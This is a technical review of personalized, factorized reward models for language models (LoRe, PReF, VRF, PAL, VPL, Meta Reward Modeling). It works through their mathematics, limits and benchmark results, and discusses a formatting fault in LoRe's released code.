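2. Start from w_0 and take one gradient step on the support set. This gives the user's weights w_u = w_0 − α∇L_support(w_0), where L_support is the logistic loss on those comparisons and α is the step size.
3. Measure the loss of w_u on the query set.
4. Adjust w_0 and the basis functions so that this loss, after the step, goes down.

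A new user goes through only the second step. In the joint training described earlier, each training user has stored weights that can be updated until they converge, and nothing prepares the functions for someone with three comparisons. Here, training scores the functions and the starting point by how well they work for people with only a few comparisons.

The gradient step is closely related to the penalty. For a single comparison, the step changes the weights by α(1 − p)f, where p is the predicted probability of the person's answer before the step. Minimizing the loss with a penalty centred on w_0 changes them by (1/λ)(1 − p)f, where p is the probability after the change. A small step size therefore has a similar effect to a strong penalty, and w_0 has the same role as the population's weights.

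Cai and colleagues also want the method to work for people who are hard to fit. In each batch of users, they set a threshold τ so that a fraction ρ of the users have a query loss above it, and multiply each user's loss L_u by

σ((L_u − τ)/γ)

where γ sets how sharply the weighting changes at the threshold. They use batches of two users, with ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. If the two losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold lies halfway between them, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40, so the harder user counts one and a half times as much. A high loss can mean that a person has unusual tastes, in which case the extra attention is useful. It can also mean that the person answers inconsistently or that the few comparisons in the query set went badly by chance, and then the model puts extra effort into fitting noise.

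Cai and colleagues removed parts one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows accuracy on unseen users in PRISM, averaged over 20 random user splits.

| Version | All unseen users | Least accurate tenth of users |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Each person's weights fitted independently, with no meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |
| No extra weight on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
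| One small network in place of the weighted basis functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |

Learning the starting point makes the largest difference, 1.8 points. Giving extra weight to hard users adds 0.4 points, about as much as results varied between data splits.

The accuracies in the right-hand column are below 50%, but they are close to what luck alone would produce. VRF's version of PRISM leaves about nine test comparisons per person. If Cai and colleagues had a similar number, and the model were right 65% of the time for every user, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37%. The column is therefore very weak evidence about whether some people are harder to serve than others, or whether the extra weight helps them.

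With batches of eight users, concentrating on the hardest tenth (ρ = 0.1) lowered overall accuracy and didn't help even the users with the worst results. Dropping the easier half of the users worked less well than the gradual weighting. Adding a second basis function improved results slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference, so Cai and colleagues used K = 2.

It is unclear how much of the method's accuracy comes from personalizing the weights. Both loops use the Adam optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step normally moves each parameter by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If new users get one such step, each of their two weights moves by only about 0.001. Unless the basis functions take very large values, everyone's reward would then be nearly the same. Accuracy on unseen users did rise as they supplied more examples, which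 suggests that adaptation has some effect. None of the three ablations checks this by skipping the step and giving everyone the starting weights, w_0. The check matters because Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from personal weights on real choices.

### Variational Reward Factorization: weights from a single forward pass

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, from April 2026, does away with fitting for new users. Its method, VRF, trains a network, the encoder, to read a person's comparisons and output a distribution over their preferences:

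1. A language model turns the preferred and the rejected response of each comparison into embeddings. The encoder receives the average of the two embeddings, which reflects what the comparison was about, and their difference, which reflects what the person liked.
2. From these it computes a normal distribution in a 64-dimensional preference space, with a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i in each dimension. The mean is a guess at the person's position based on that one comparison, and the standard deviation is meant to express how vague the guess is.
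3. VRF multiplies the distributions from all the comparisons together. The combined mean is an average in which each comparison counts in proportion to 1/σ_i². Two comparisons with means of 0 and 3 and variances of 1 and 2 give a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.67.
4. Each of the K basis functions has its own normal distribution in the same space. VRF measures the squared Wasserstein distance d_k from the person to each of them, which here is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, averaged over the dimensions.
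5. The person's weight on function k is proportional to e^(−d_k/τ), so nearby functions get the most weight. With two functions at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, the weights are (0.57, 0.43) if the temperature τ is 1, and (0.95, 0.05) if it is 0.1.

All of this training uses data from other people. The encoder uses what it learned from them to estimate what a new person's few comparisons don't determine, much as logistic regression uses the population centre. A penalty strengthens this effect by keeping each person's distribution close to those of the basis functions.

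The calculation takes 0.6 milliseconds per person, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights by gradient descent. These times exclude the time the language model needs to read the comparisons. The difference is negligible for one person who has just spent several minutes answering questions, but for a million people the calculation takes ten minutes instead of about a day or more.

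VRF's uncertainty estimate leaves out disagreement between a person's comparisons. The variance in step 3 always shrinks with more comparisons, by an amount that doesn't depend on whether they agree. If the individual σ_i are the same, ten comparisons that place a person in ten different spots give the same variance as ten that place them in one. The encoder computes each σ_i from a single comparison, so no σ_i can reflect that Dana contradicted herself.

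A vague estimate also doesn't necessarily lead to cautious weights. If all the basis functions had the same standard deviations, Dana's uncertainty would add the same amount to every distance and cancel out in step 5. When the standard deviations differ, her uncertainty shifts her weights towards the functions whose standard deviations are similar to her own, which is different from shifting them towards the average person's weights.

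Uncertainty enters a second time through the training loss. Given a person's weights w_k and a pair with differences f_k, VRF computes the mean m = Σ_k w_k f_k and the variance s² = Σ_k w_k (f_k − m)². It then uses

P(preferred) = σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

For weights of (0.6, 0.4) and a pair with f = (2, −1), the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 2.16. Accounting for the variance lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.64. In training, comparisons with larger variance have less effect on the functions and the weights.

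This variance comes from disagreement between the functions, so it is zero for someone with all their weight on one function, even if that weight was estimated from a single answer. It stays high for someone who cares about detail and warmth equally, even after thousands of answers. The loss therefore discounts people with mixed tastes as well as people the model has little data on. The discount divides m by a positive number, so it never changes which response the model predicts, and any gain in accuracy has to come from its effect on training.

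The ablations show such a gain. The table gives accuracy on unseen users, averaged over five random seeds. The users in PersonalLLM are artificial mixtures of ten reward models, while people made the choices in the other two datasets.

| Version | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary logistic loss, without the discount | 92.5% | 60.8% | 58.1% |
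| Nothing to keep the functions' distributions apart | 91.4% | 60.8% | 58.2% |
| No penalty on people's distributions | 93.5% | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| Penalty pulls towards a standard normal distribution | 91.4% | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| Plain average of the comparisons in step 3 | 95.0% | 61.8% | 60.6% |

The discount and the separation of the functions matter most, each adding more than three points on PRISM. Weighting comparisons by their certainty adds one point there and almost nothing on PersonalLLM, so the encoder's estimates of vagueness contribute little. The fifth row supports the earlier argument about where a penalty should pull users. On two of the three datasets, pulling everyone towards an arbitrary centre was worse than using no pull, while pulling them towards the regions that the functions occupy was better than either. As with Meta Reward Modeling, no version gives all users the same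 weights, so these differences show which parts help the whole model but not how much of its accuracy comes from distinguishing between users.

A model that discounts uncertain predictions should also give probabilities that better match how often its predictions are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two. On PRISM, VRF's error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for an ordinary reward model. It was also lower on TL;DR with 100 comparisons per training user (0.076 against 0.135), but slightly higher with 150 (0.122 against 0.116). The ordinary model was overconfident, and dividing all its rewards by a constant might have corrected much of this without any estimate of uncertainty.

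VRF and Meta Reward Modeling both work with whatever comparisons a person has made. Either could in principle be combined with asking users well-chosen questions, which Cai and colleagues list as future work. Logistic regression has an advantage here because fitting it already produces the Hessian used to choose the next question.

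## Which preferences can a weighted sum of shared functions not express?

Whatever method we use to fit a new person's weights, we assume that some set of weights describes their preferences well. The model is linear in the weights, but the basis functions can have any shape, so this assumption rules out fewer people than the word "linear" suggests.

### Someone who likes medium length best

Emil likes responses of about 300 words. If length is the only basis function, his reward is a weight times the length, so the model can rank either the longest or the shortest response first, but not one of medium length.

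Ideal-point models, which suit people like Emil, place people and responses in the same space and assume that a person prefers the response closer to their own point. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) credit the idea to the psychologist Clyde Coombs and use it to build a personal reward model. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), political scientists have long used ideal points to describe people who disagree along a few dimensions.

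Let ℓ be a response's length in hundreds of words and a the length a person likes best. If the reward falls with the squared distance, it is

−(ℓ − a)² = −ℓ² + 2aℓ − a²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons. The rest is a weighted sum of two basis functions, ℓ with a weight of 2a and −ℓ² with a weight of 1. Only the first weight differs between people. Farah, who prefers 500 words, needs no functions that Emil doesn't:

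| | Weights on ℓ and −ℓ² | 100 words | 300 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil (a = 3) | (6, 1) | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Farah (a = 5) | (10, 1) | 9 | 21 | 25 |

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, do the same expansion for d qualities. A matrix M, shared by everyone, determines how much each quality counts towards the distance. For a response at position v and a person at position a, the reward is

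−(v − a)ᵀM(v − a) = −vᵀMv + 2aᵀMv − aᵀMa

This takes d functions with personal weights plus one function, −vᵀMv, with the same weight for everyone, so K = d + 1. If each person had their own M, they would also need personal weights on every square and product of two qualities. With ten qualities, that makes 65 functions instead of 11. Canal and colleagues show that when enough users share M, each person needs to make on the order of d comparisons instead of d².

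A model with unrestricted weights can represent more people than an ideal-point model. Someone with a weight of zero on −ℓ² always wants longer responses. Someone with a negative weight prefers very short and very long responses to medium ones, a preference that no ideal point can describe.

The expansion depends on the distance being squared. If a response's appeal instead fell in proportion to the distance itself, −|ℓ − a|, each preferred length a would give a curve with a kink at ℓ = a. No finite set of basis functions could produce all of these curves exactly, though a handful could come close.

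### How PAL departs from the weighted sum

In PAL, the K shared objects are prototype points p_1 to p_K, and a person's ideal point is a weighted average of them, Σ_k w_k p_k, under the simplex constraint. If PAL measured squared distance directly in the space of the prototypes, it would be a weighted sum of K basis functions, each scoring closeness to one prototype. For example, with prototypes at 100 and 500 words and weights of one half each,

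−½(ℓ − 1)² − ½(ℓ − 5)² = −(ℓ − 3)² − 4

which is Emil's reward apart from a constant.

Chen and colleagues propose two versions. Model A passes both the response's embedding and the person's ideal point through a neural network f, and then measures the squared distance between the results. (They call this distance the reward, although a lower value is better.) Reversing the sign and expanding the square gives

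−‖f(e(x, y))‖² + 2 f(Σ_k w_k p_k) · f(e(x, y)) + a constant for each person

The reward is still a weighted sum of the outputs of f plus one shared function, but the weights are now a non-linear function of w, the K numbers stored for the person. Someone halfway between two prototypes no longer has a reward halfway between theirs, and the loss is generally not convex in w, so fitting a new person can stop at a poor solution. Fitting the values of f at the person's ideal point directly would make the problem convex again, but there may be far more than K of these values, and they would no longer have to correspond to a combination of the prototypes.

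Model B lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces the distance with an inner product, so the score is Σ_k w_k g_k(x) · f(y), where g_k(x) is prototype k's position for prompt x. Bose and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their own model, with φ_k(x, y) = g_k(x) · f(y). Model B is therefore linear in the personal weights.

### Brevity for facts, length for advice

Grace wants short answers to factual questions and long ones when she asks for advice. Her weights are the same for every prompt, but the basis functions can depend on the prompt. If one function equals the answer's length for advice requests and minus its length for factual questions, a weight of 1 on that function expresses both preferences.

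This function is enough if everyone shares Grace's pattern or has the opposite one. Farah wants long answers to everything, so the model needs to separate the two cases:

| | Weight on length for factual questions | Weight on length for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | −1 | 1 |
| Farah | 1 | 1 |

With four qualities and five kinds of prompt, there could be as many as 20 functions, but the model needs only one for each independent way in which people differ. If people who want long advice also want long explanations, one function can cover both. If the two preferences are unrelated, a new user has to answer questions about each kind of prompt. Two factual answers score the same on every function that applies only to advice, so comparing them doesn't help estimate the user's weights on those functions.

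The way a model computes its basis functions also affects which preferences it can express. LoRe and RBD apply a linear map to a frozen embedding. If one coordinate of the embedding contained the response's length and another the kind of prompt, the map could only add the two, and the prompt's part would cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The model could then only describe users who want longer responses to every prompt or shorter responses to every prompt. To describe Grace, it needs the product of the two coordinates. A linear map can't compute that product, so the embedding must already contain it. It may well, since the network that produces the embedding processes the prompt and response together. RFM can learn such a product during training, as can PAL's Model B, which multiplies features of the prompt by features of the response.

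A basis function can't depend on circumstances that the prompt doesn't reveal. If Grace wants short answers whenever she is in a hurry, but never says that she is, the model can only treat her choices as inconsistent.

### Tastes that the learned functions miss

A weighted sum of shared functions can't express a preference for a quality that none of the functions measure. Barreto and colleagues write that their model can adapt to a person "even if their preferences are not reflected in the training data", but this is true only when those preferences are new combinations of qualities that the basis functions already capture. Their tests with simulated users covered only preferences of this kind.

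Suppose the basis functions are detail and warmth, but Iris cares about detail and humour. Her true weights on detail, warmth and humour are (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the differences between responses in these three qualities are independent and equally large on average, the closest reward the model can give her is the projection of her own reward onto detail and warmth. This has weights (0.6, 0) and omits humour, the quality she cares about most. If one response scores 1 higher than another on detail but 2 lower on humour, Iris's true reward for it is lower by 1 (0.6 − 1.6 = −1), while the projection rates it higher by 0.6. The model therefore favours the response she likes less.

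The correlation between the model's reward differences and Iris's is 0.6. For normally distributed differences with correlation ρ, the share of pairs that the model and Iris rank the same way is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, here about 70%. More answers from Iris won't raise this share, because her weights on detail and warmth are already the best available. In practice, the fitted weight on detail would also be too small, because choices she makes for humour look like noise.

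If funny responses also tend to be warm, the model can use warmth as a substitute for humour. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, it would rank 67% of pairs correctly for someone who cares only about humour, instead of 50%. But it would recommend warm responses to this person even when they aren't funny.

The shared functions are more likely to leave out a rare taste because we fit them to everybody's comparisons together. Suppose 1,000 people have supplied equal amounts of data, and we can add one more function. Ten people care about humour, with a weight of 0.8, and 300 care about formality, with a weight of 0.3 in one direction or the other. For small reward differences, a function lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the number of people who care about it times the square of their weight. The product is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 for humour and 300 × 0.09 = 27 for formality, so the new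 function will capture formality, although humour matters far more to the people who care about it. The ten would need weights above about 1.6 to reverse this. Giving more weight to users with a high loss, as Cai and colleagues do, would help humour somewhat.

The training data may also contain nobody with the taste. If 1% of people care about humour, a random sample of 60 raters, the number Barreto and colleagues used by default, has a 55% chance of including none of them. Their simulations couldn't reveal this problem because all 13 features mattered to every rater.

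A developer might notice Iris because the model still predicts her choices badly after she has answered many questions. The model would also predict badly for someone who answers carelessly, but the developer could tell the two apart by asking a few questions twice, since Iris would mostly repeat her answers. If she answered enough questions, the developer could then learn an additional function for her alone, as Katz and colleagues did for drivers.

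### Preferences that go round in a circle

A reward can't represent preferences that form a cycle, however many basis functions we use. Suppose someone chooses the more accurate of two responses, or the shorter one if their accuracy scores differ by at most one point. Response A scores 9 for accuracy and has 500 words, B scores 8 and has 300, and C scores 7 and has 100. This person prefers B to A and C to B, because each is shorter and only one point less accurate. But they prefer A to C, because A is two points more accurate.

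No reward function can represent a person who prefers response B to A, C to B, and A to C. The differences r(B) − r(A), r(C) − r(B) and r(A) − r(C) would all have to be positive, but they sum to zero. If the person follows this cycle 90% of the time on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts each choice with a probability of 0.50, as it would for someone indifferent among them.

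To find a circular preference (A over B, B over C, but C over A), we need one person's choices on all three pairs from the same three responses. A dataset with one pair per prompt doesn't have these, so we can't use it to estimate how common circular preferences are.

Personal rewards remove preference cycles that arise only from pooling people's preferences. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward fits all these majorities, but each person's own ranking is consistent, and a personal model can represent all three rankings.

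To represent one person's cyclic preferences, we could replace the basis functions with functions of a pair of responses, ψ_k(x, y, y′), that change sign when y and y′ are swapped. The model would still be linear in the weights, so fitting them would still be a convex problem. But it would no longer score a single response, which is the purpose of a reward model.

### Variational preference learning: a non-linear user code

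*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which does not use a weighted sum. Like VRF, VPL uses an encoder to turn a user's comparisons into a normal distribution, here over a vector z, the user code. The model draws z from this distribution and joins it to the response's embedding e(x, y). A second network, the decoder, turns the result into the reward r(e(x, y), z). Training maximizes the probability of people's choices, minus a penalty for user distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution. A new user again needs no fitting. In the language-model experiments, the encoder received between two and eight of the user's answers.

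VPL's decoder can combine the user code z and the response embedding in any way, so a short code can describe people for whom a weighted sum would need many functions. For example, if a person's reward for a response of length ℓ is −|ℓ − a|, where a is their preferred length, no finite set of basis functions covers every value of a. VPL can store a as a single number in z, and a decoder with two hidden units can compute the reward exactly. A weighted sum with enough functions could fit the same rewards for any finite table of people and pairs, so VPL's advantage is that it can require inferring fewer numbers per person. VPL still can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because each user code gives one reward per response and the Bradley–Terry model always favors the response with the higher reward.

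The tradeoff is that adapting VPL to a user is no longer a convex problem. Suppose someone prefers 300 words to 500, and we use gradient descent to estimate their preferred length z, in hundreds of words, starting from z = 6. If the reward is the negative squared distance from z, the reward difference is (5 − z)² − (3 − z)² = 16 − 4z, so lowering z always improves the fit and gradient descent lowers it. If the reward is the negative absolute distance, the difference is |5 − z| − |3 − z|, which equals −2 for every z above 5. The gradient is therefore zero at z = 6, and the estimate stays there even though the model gives the person's choice a probability of only 0.12.

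The encoder avoids this search, but its output is not guaranteed to be the best code for a particular person. More answers help only as far as the encoder has learned to use them.

### When the user codes stop carrying information

The encoder can also fail completely. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often gives every user the same code, which reduces it to an ordinary reward model. Researchers had already seen this failure, called posterior collapse, in other models with variational encoders. Kim and Kim attribute it to sparse, ambiguous comparisons and to powerful decoders. Early in training, the codes are unreliable and the decoder can already predict many choices from the text alone, so it learns to ignore z. The penalty then pulls all codes to the standard normal distribution.

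They tested this with simulated users who judged responses by one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness. Across two sizes of Llama 3 model and three penalty strengths, 0% of the code's dimensions varied noticeably between users in all six settings. With only two types of user, the codes collapsed at the weakest penalty but mostly stayed active at stronger ones, so too strong a penalty can't be the whole explanation. Active codes weren't necessarily useful either, since VPL's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of an ordinary reward model's whether or not the codes had collapsed.

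Poddar and colleagues had reported codes that separated the same kinds of simulated users, using the much smaller GPT-2. They had also trained on several different samples of each user's answers for every new comparison, which they considered essential for larger datasets. The contrast fits Kim and Kim's explanation that strong decoders make collapse more likely. So does Kim and Kim's own test on a simple dataset about pets, where the codes worked with a 3-billion-parameter model but collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* instead attributes the collapse to VPL inferring each user in isolation.

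To fix this, Kim and Kim imagine an opposite of each user, who makes the reverse choice on every pair. When VPL worked, the mean of the opposite's code was roughly the user's with its sign reversed, but when VPL collapsed, the two codes were identical. Swap-guided preference learning adds a term to the loss that rewards this mirroring, and also changes the encoder and decoder. The codes stayed active in every setting, and accuracy with four types of user rose by more than four points, so the collapsed models had missed real differences between the simulated users.

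Logistic regression on fixed basis functions automatically has the mirror property if its penalty is centred on zero. Reversing all of Dana's choices flips the sign of every difference vector, which flips the sign of the fitted weights. The mirror property disappears if we centre the penalty on the population's weights, and the simplex constraint rules it out because a person's weights can't be negative. Losing this property can be an improvement, since few people want the exact opposite of what everyone else wants. A weighted sum avoids this kind of collapse because a new person's answers affect their weights directly, without passing through an encoder whose output could stop depending on them during training.

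## What accuracy do the published comparisons report?

Most published tests of factorized reward models measure held-out pairwise accuracy for unseen users. The model adapts to a new user with some of that person's comparisons, and its accuracy is the share of the remaining comparisons it ranks correctly. Random guessing would get 50%, and the baseline is an ordinary reward model.

Reported accuracies for unseen users range from about 57% to 96%. Most of that spread comes from the test data, because some of the users are simulated with formulas and others are real people.

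### Who makes the choices?

| Test bed | Source of the choices | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Weighted sums of ten reward models' scores | 45 per seen user, 9 per unseen user |
| Attributes | A language model playing 84 people with two traits each | 100 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 annotators who judged summaries | 100 or 150 per seen user, 50 per unseen user |
| PRISM | Participants in live conversations with language models | About 4 |

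The numbers for Attributes come from PReF and the rest from LoRe.

PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts, each with responses from eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Bose and colleagues create each user by drawing ten non-negative weights that sum to one, then score each response with the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. For each prompt, the user prefers the response with the highest weighted sum to the one with the lowest.

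PersonalLLM generates its users' preferences from the factorized model, with K = 10 and LoRe's simplex constraint. Success on PersonalLLM shows that a method can recover weighted sums when users' preferences have that form, but it is not evidence that real people's preferences do. The pairs are also easy, since users only compare their favourite response with their least favourite and never contradict themselves.

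The parameter α controls how evenly each user's weight is spread across the ten reward models. At α = 0.001, which Bose and colleagues call "very diverse", nearly every user puts almost all their weight on one model. Each model is then the main one for about 100 of the 1,000 seen users, so adapting to an unseen user mostly means identifying their main model. Bose and colleagues call α = 0.1 "near uniform", but a typical user's weight is still concentrated on about two models.

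For Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, such as preferring long or short answers. Each user has one trait from each of two attributes, which gives 84 combinations. Each trait belongs to 12 of the 84 users, so an unseen user is usually a new combination of familiar traits. These users are close to the weighted sums that a factorized model assumes, though they don't match them exactly.

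In the TL;DR dataset, workers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 judgements each and split them into 20 seen and 20 unseen users. Real people made these choices, but people who label summaries of strangers' posts may disagree less than people who choose answers for themselves. Twenty unseen users are too few to represent a population.

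PRISM is the closest of the four to the intended use. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and split the rest into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. They used half of each person's conversations for fitting, which gave an average of 3.87 comparisons per unseen user. PReF's tests used a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o made the choices instead of the participants.

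### LoRe against a single reward

Bose and colleagues gave every method the same frozen embeddings and repeated each experiment on 20 random splits. Their single reward model is a linear function of the embedding, trained on everybody's comparisons. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen users.

| Test bed | Single reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe | LoRe's lead over the single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
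| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 | 6.9 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.01 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 | 3.0 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 6.2 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 2.4 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 10.0 |

The standard deviations between splits are between 0.7 and 1.5 points, so most of these leads are well outside the noise.

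On PersonalLLM, a single reward model shared by all users ranks 86.4% of pairs correctly, even when nearly all users each follow just one of ten reward models. The ten models evidently rank most of these best-and-worst pairs the same way. LoRe cuts the remaining error by about half, and its advantage over the shared model shrinks as users become more alike, as expected.

On TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the single reward drops from 6.2 to 2.4 points when the seen users supply 150 comparisons each instead of 100, because the single reward gains 4.3 points and LoRe gains 0.5. With 100 comparisons from each of 20 people, the single reward had to fit 4,096 numbers to 2,000 choices and was clearly short of data, so differences between annotators can't explain all of its deficit there.

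The 10-point lead on PRISM is the largest in the table, although users there supplied the fewest comparisons. This would be remarkable if it held up, because RFM needed more than five comparisons per person to beat a single reward, even with simulated users who never contradicted themselves. PAL's results on PRISM also suggest that adapting to new users is difficult, since it nearly matched LoRe on seen users (70.8% against 71.0%) but fell to 59.0% on unseen ones.

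VPL and PAL may have been at a disadvantage. Bose and colleagues used the architecture and training settings from each method's original implementation, except that they chose PAL's number of prototypes by cross-validation. On embeddings of this size, VPL has about 2.4 million trainable parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as LoRe has on PRISM if K = 5. When Bose and colleagues gave the models more examples from unseen users, LoRe's accuracy rose steadily, but the accuracy of VPL and PAL barely changed because their descriptions of the users hardly changed.

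### PReF at 5, 10 and 20 answers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on Attributes. They gave each method the same number of tuning experiments and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±2 points. PReF and VPL have similar accuracy after five answers, and PReF is more accurate after 20. VPL stops improving after ten answers, which fits what Bose and colleagues found.

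It isn't clear what the percentages measure. Shenfeld and colleagues call them AUC (the area under the ROC curve) in the text, but win rates over the initial model's responses in the caption. AUC would describe how well the reward predicts a user's choices, while a win rate would also depend on how well the language model turns the reward into better text. Both measures are 50% for a method that has learned nothing about the user, so the ranking of the three methods means much the same either way. But neither measure is pairwise accuracy, so the numbers can't be compared with LoRe's.

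In separate tests with fewer than ten answers from the new user, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than that of a single reward model. A separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as many answers as PReF to do equally well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a much simpler form of personalization, using instructions that each PRISM participant had written to tell a language model how to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five answers to its questions and 80.2% after ten. However, real participants wrote the instructions, while a language model simulating them answered PReF's questions and judged the results. PReF could therefore learn the simulated judge's preferences directly, but the instructions could help only as far as the simulation resembled the person.

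Only one of PReF's tests, the study with 28 volunteers, relied entirely on choices made by people. The volunteers preferred the adapted responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%, which is entirely above 50%. The study didn't include responses adapted to someone else's weights, or to the same weights for everyone. If most volunteers liked longer answers than GPT-4o gives by default, for example, PReF could have won without capturing any differences between the volunteers.

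### The same comparisons with a different network

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* repeats LoRe's comparisons on the same three datasets and adds PReF and VRF. Every method starts from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and trains the whole network instead of leaving the embeddings frozen. The accuracies for unseen users are percentages averaged over five seeds.

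| Test bed | Single reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.01 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 88.7 | 94.7 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 96.4 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 60.4 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | 60.2 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

LoRe now does worse than the single reward in every PersonalLLM setting, although the users there satisfy its assumptions exactly. On PRISM, where it had led by 10 points, it now trails by half a point, which is within the noise. PReF does even worse on unseen PersonalLLM users, scoring 81.1% in the most diverse setting compared with 94.4% on seen users. PReF's starting point relies on several people judging the same pair, but PersonalLLM's users mostly judge different pairs, which may explain part of the gap.

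The two sets of results show that the benefit of a factorized model over a single reward depends heavily on the implementation. They don't show that LoRe's method is bad, because joint training is harder when the whole network can change, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. LoRe, PReF and VRF each come out ahead in their own papers' tables. A single reward can also do better on PersonalLLM than Bose and colleagues' baseline suggests, reaching 90.5% here against 86.4% in their paper.

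VRF leads the single reward by 4.6 points on the most diverse PersonalLLM users, but by only 2.0 on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. Without its discount for uncertain predictions, VRF scores 58.1% on PRISM, below the single reward's 60.2%. The discount makes VRF less prone to fit noise, and the single reward had no comparable safeguard. A fairer test would add one, such as a penalty tuned on validation data.

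VRF's advantage over PAL on PRISM was also largest, at 1.9 points, when each unseen user supplied a single comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents this as evidence that VRF can infer preferences from very little data. But one comparison contains hardly any information about a person, so the advantage may instead come from VRF better predicting what people in general prefer.

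### Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM

Cai and colleagues report 64.9% accuracy for unseen PRISM users, which is higher than VRF's 61.6%. Their version without meta-learning, the closest to a plain factorized model like LoRe, also beat VRF, with 63.1%.

According to its model card, the released version of *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger network than VRF's. The larger network alone could account for the difference in accuracy between the two methods.

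The card also suggests that new users get only one gradient step, which would barely change their weights. Its evaluation command makes one pass over a user's examples, and in the card's example code a pass is a single step. If Cai and colleagues used these settings for their published results, the 64.9% accuracy comes mostly from a good shared reward, unless training had made the starting weights tiny.

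### A formatting fault in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues found in 2026 that LoRe's released code formatted preferred and rejected responses differently. It stored each preferred response as plain text but stored rejected responses as a list. When the code then prepared the text for embedding, a rejected response such as

Try a warm bath.

became

['Try a warm bath.']

with the brackets and quotation marks included. A model could therefore identify the preferred response in every pair by its punctuation. The held-out pairs had the same fault, so high accuracy on them proved nothing. Eldagla and colleagues add that the fault made all the basis functions converge on the one direction in the embedding that detected the formatting.

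Eldagla and colleagues corrected the code so that both responses had the same format. They also removed 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response, because the original code had embedded an empty pair of brackets in its place. Held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model. They say private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the fault also affected LoRe's published accuracies.

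### Which published results does the fault affect?

The fault certainly affects PRISM in the released code, because Eldagla and colleagues had to recompute their PRISM embeddings after finding it. The drop from 0.98 to 0.59 is probably for PRISM too. They don't name the dataset, but the pretrained reward model's accuracy is 0.59 on PRISM and 0.64 on their other collection of human choices.

They don't mention TL;DR or PersonalLLM. A list is a natural way to store PRISM's rejected responses, since a participant can reject several in one turn. The other two datasets have exactly one rejected response per comparison, so the fault is less likely there. Only the code that prepared each dataset could show whether the fault is present.

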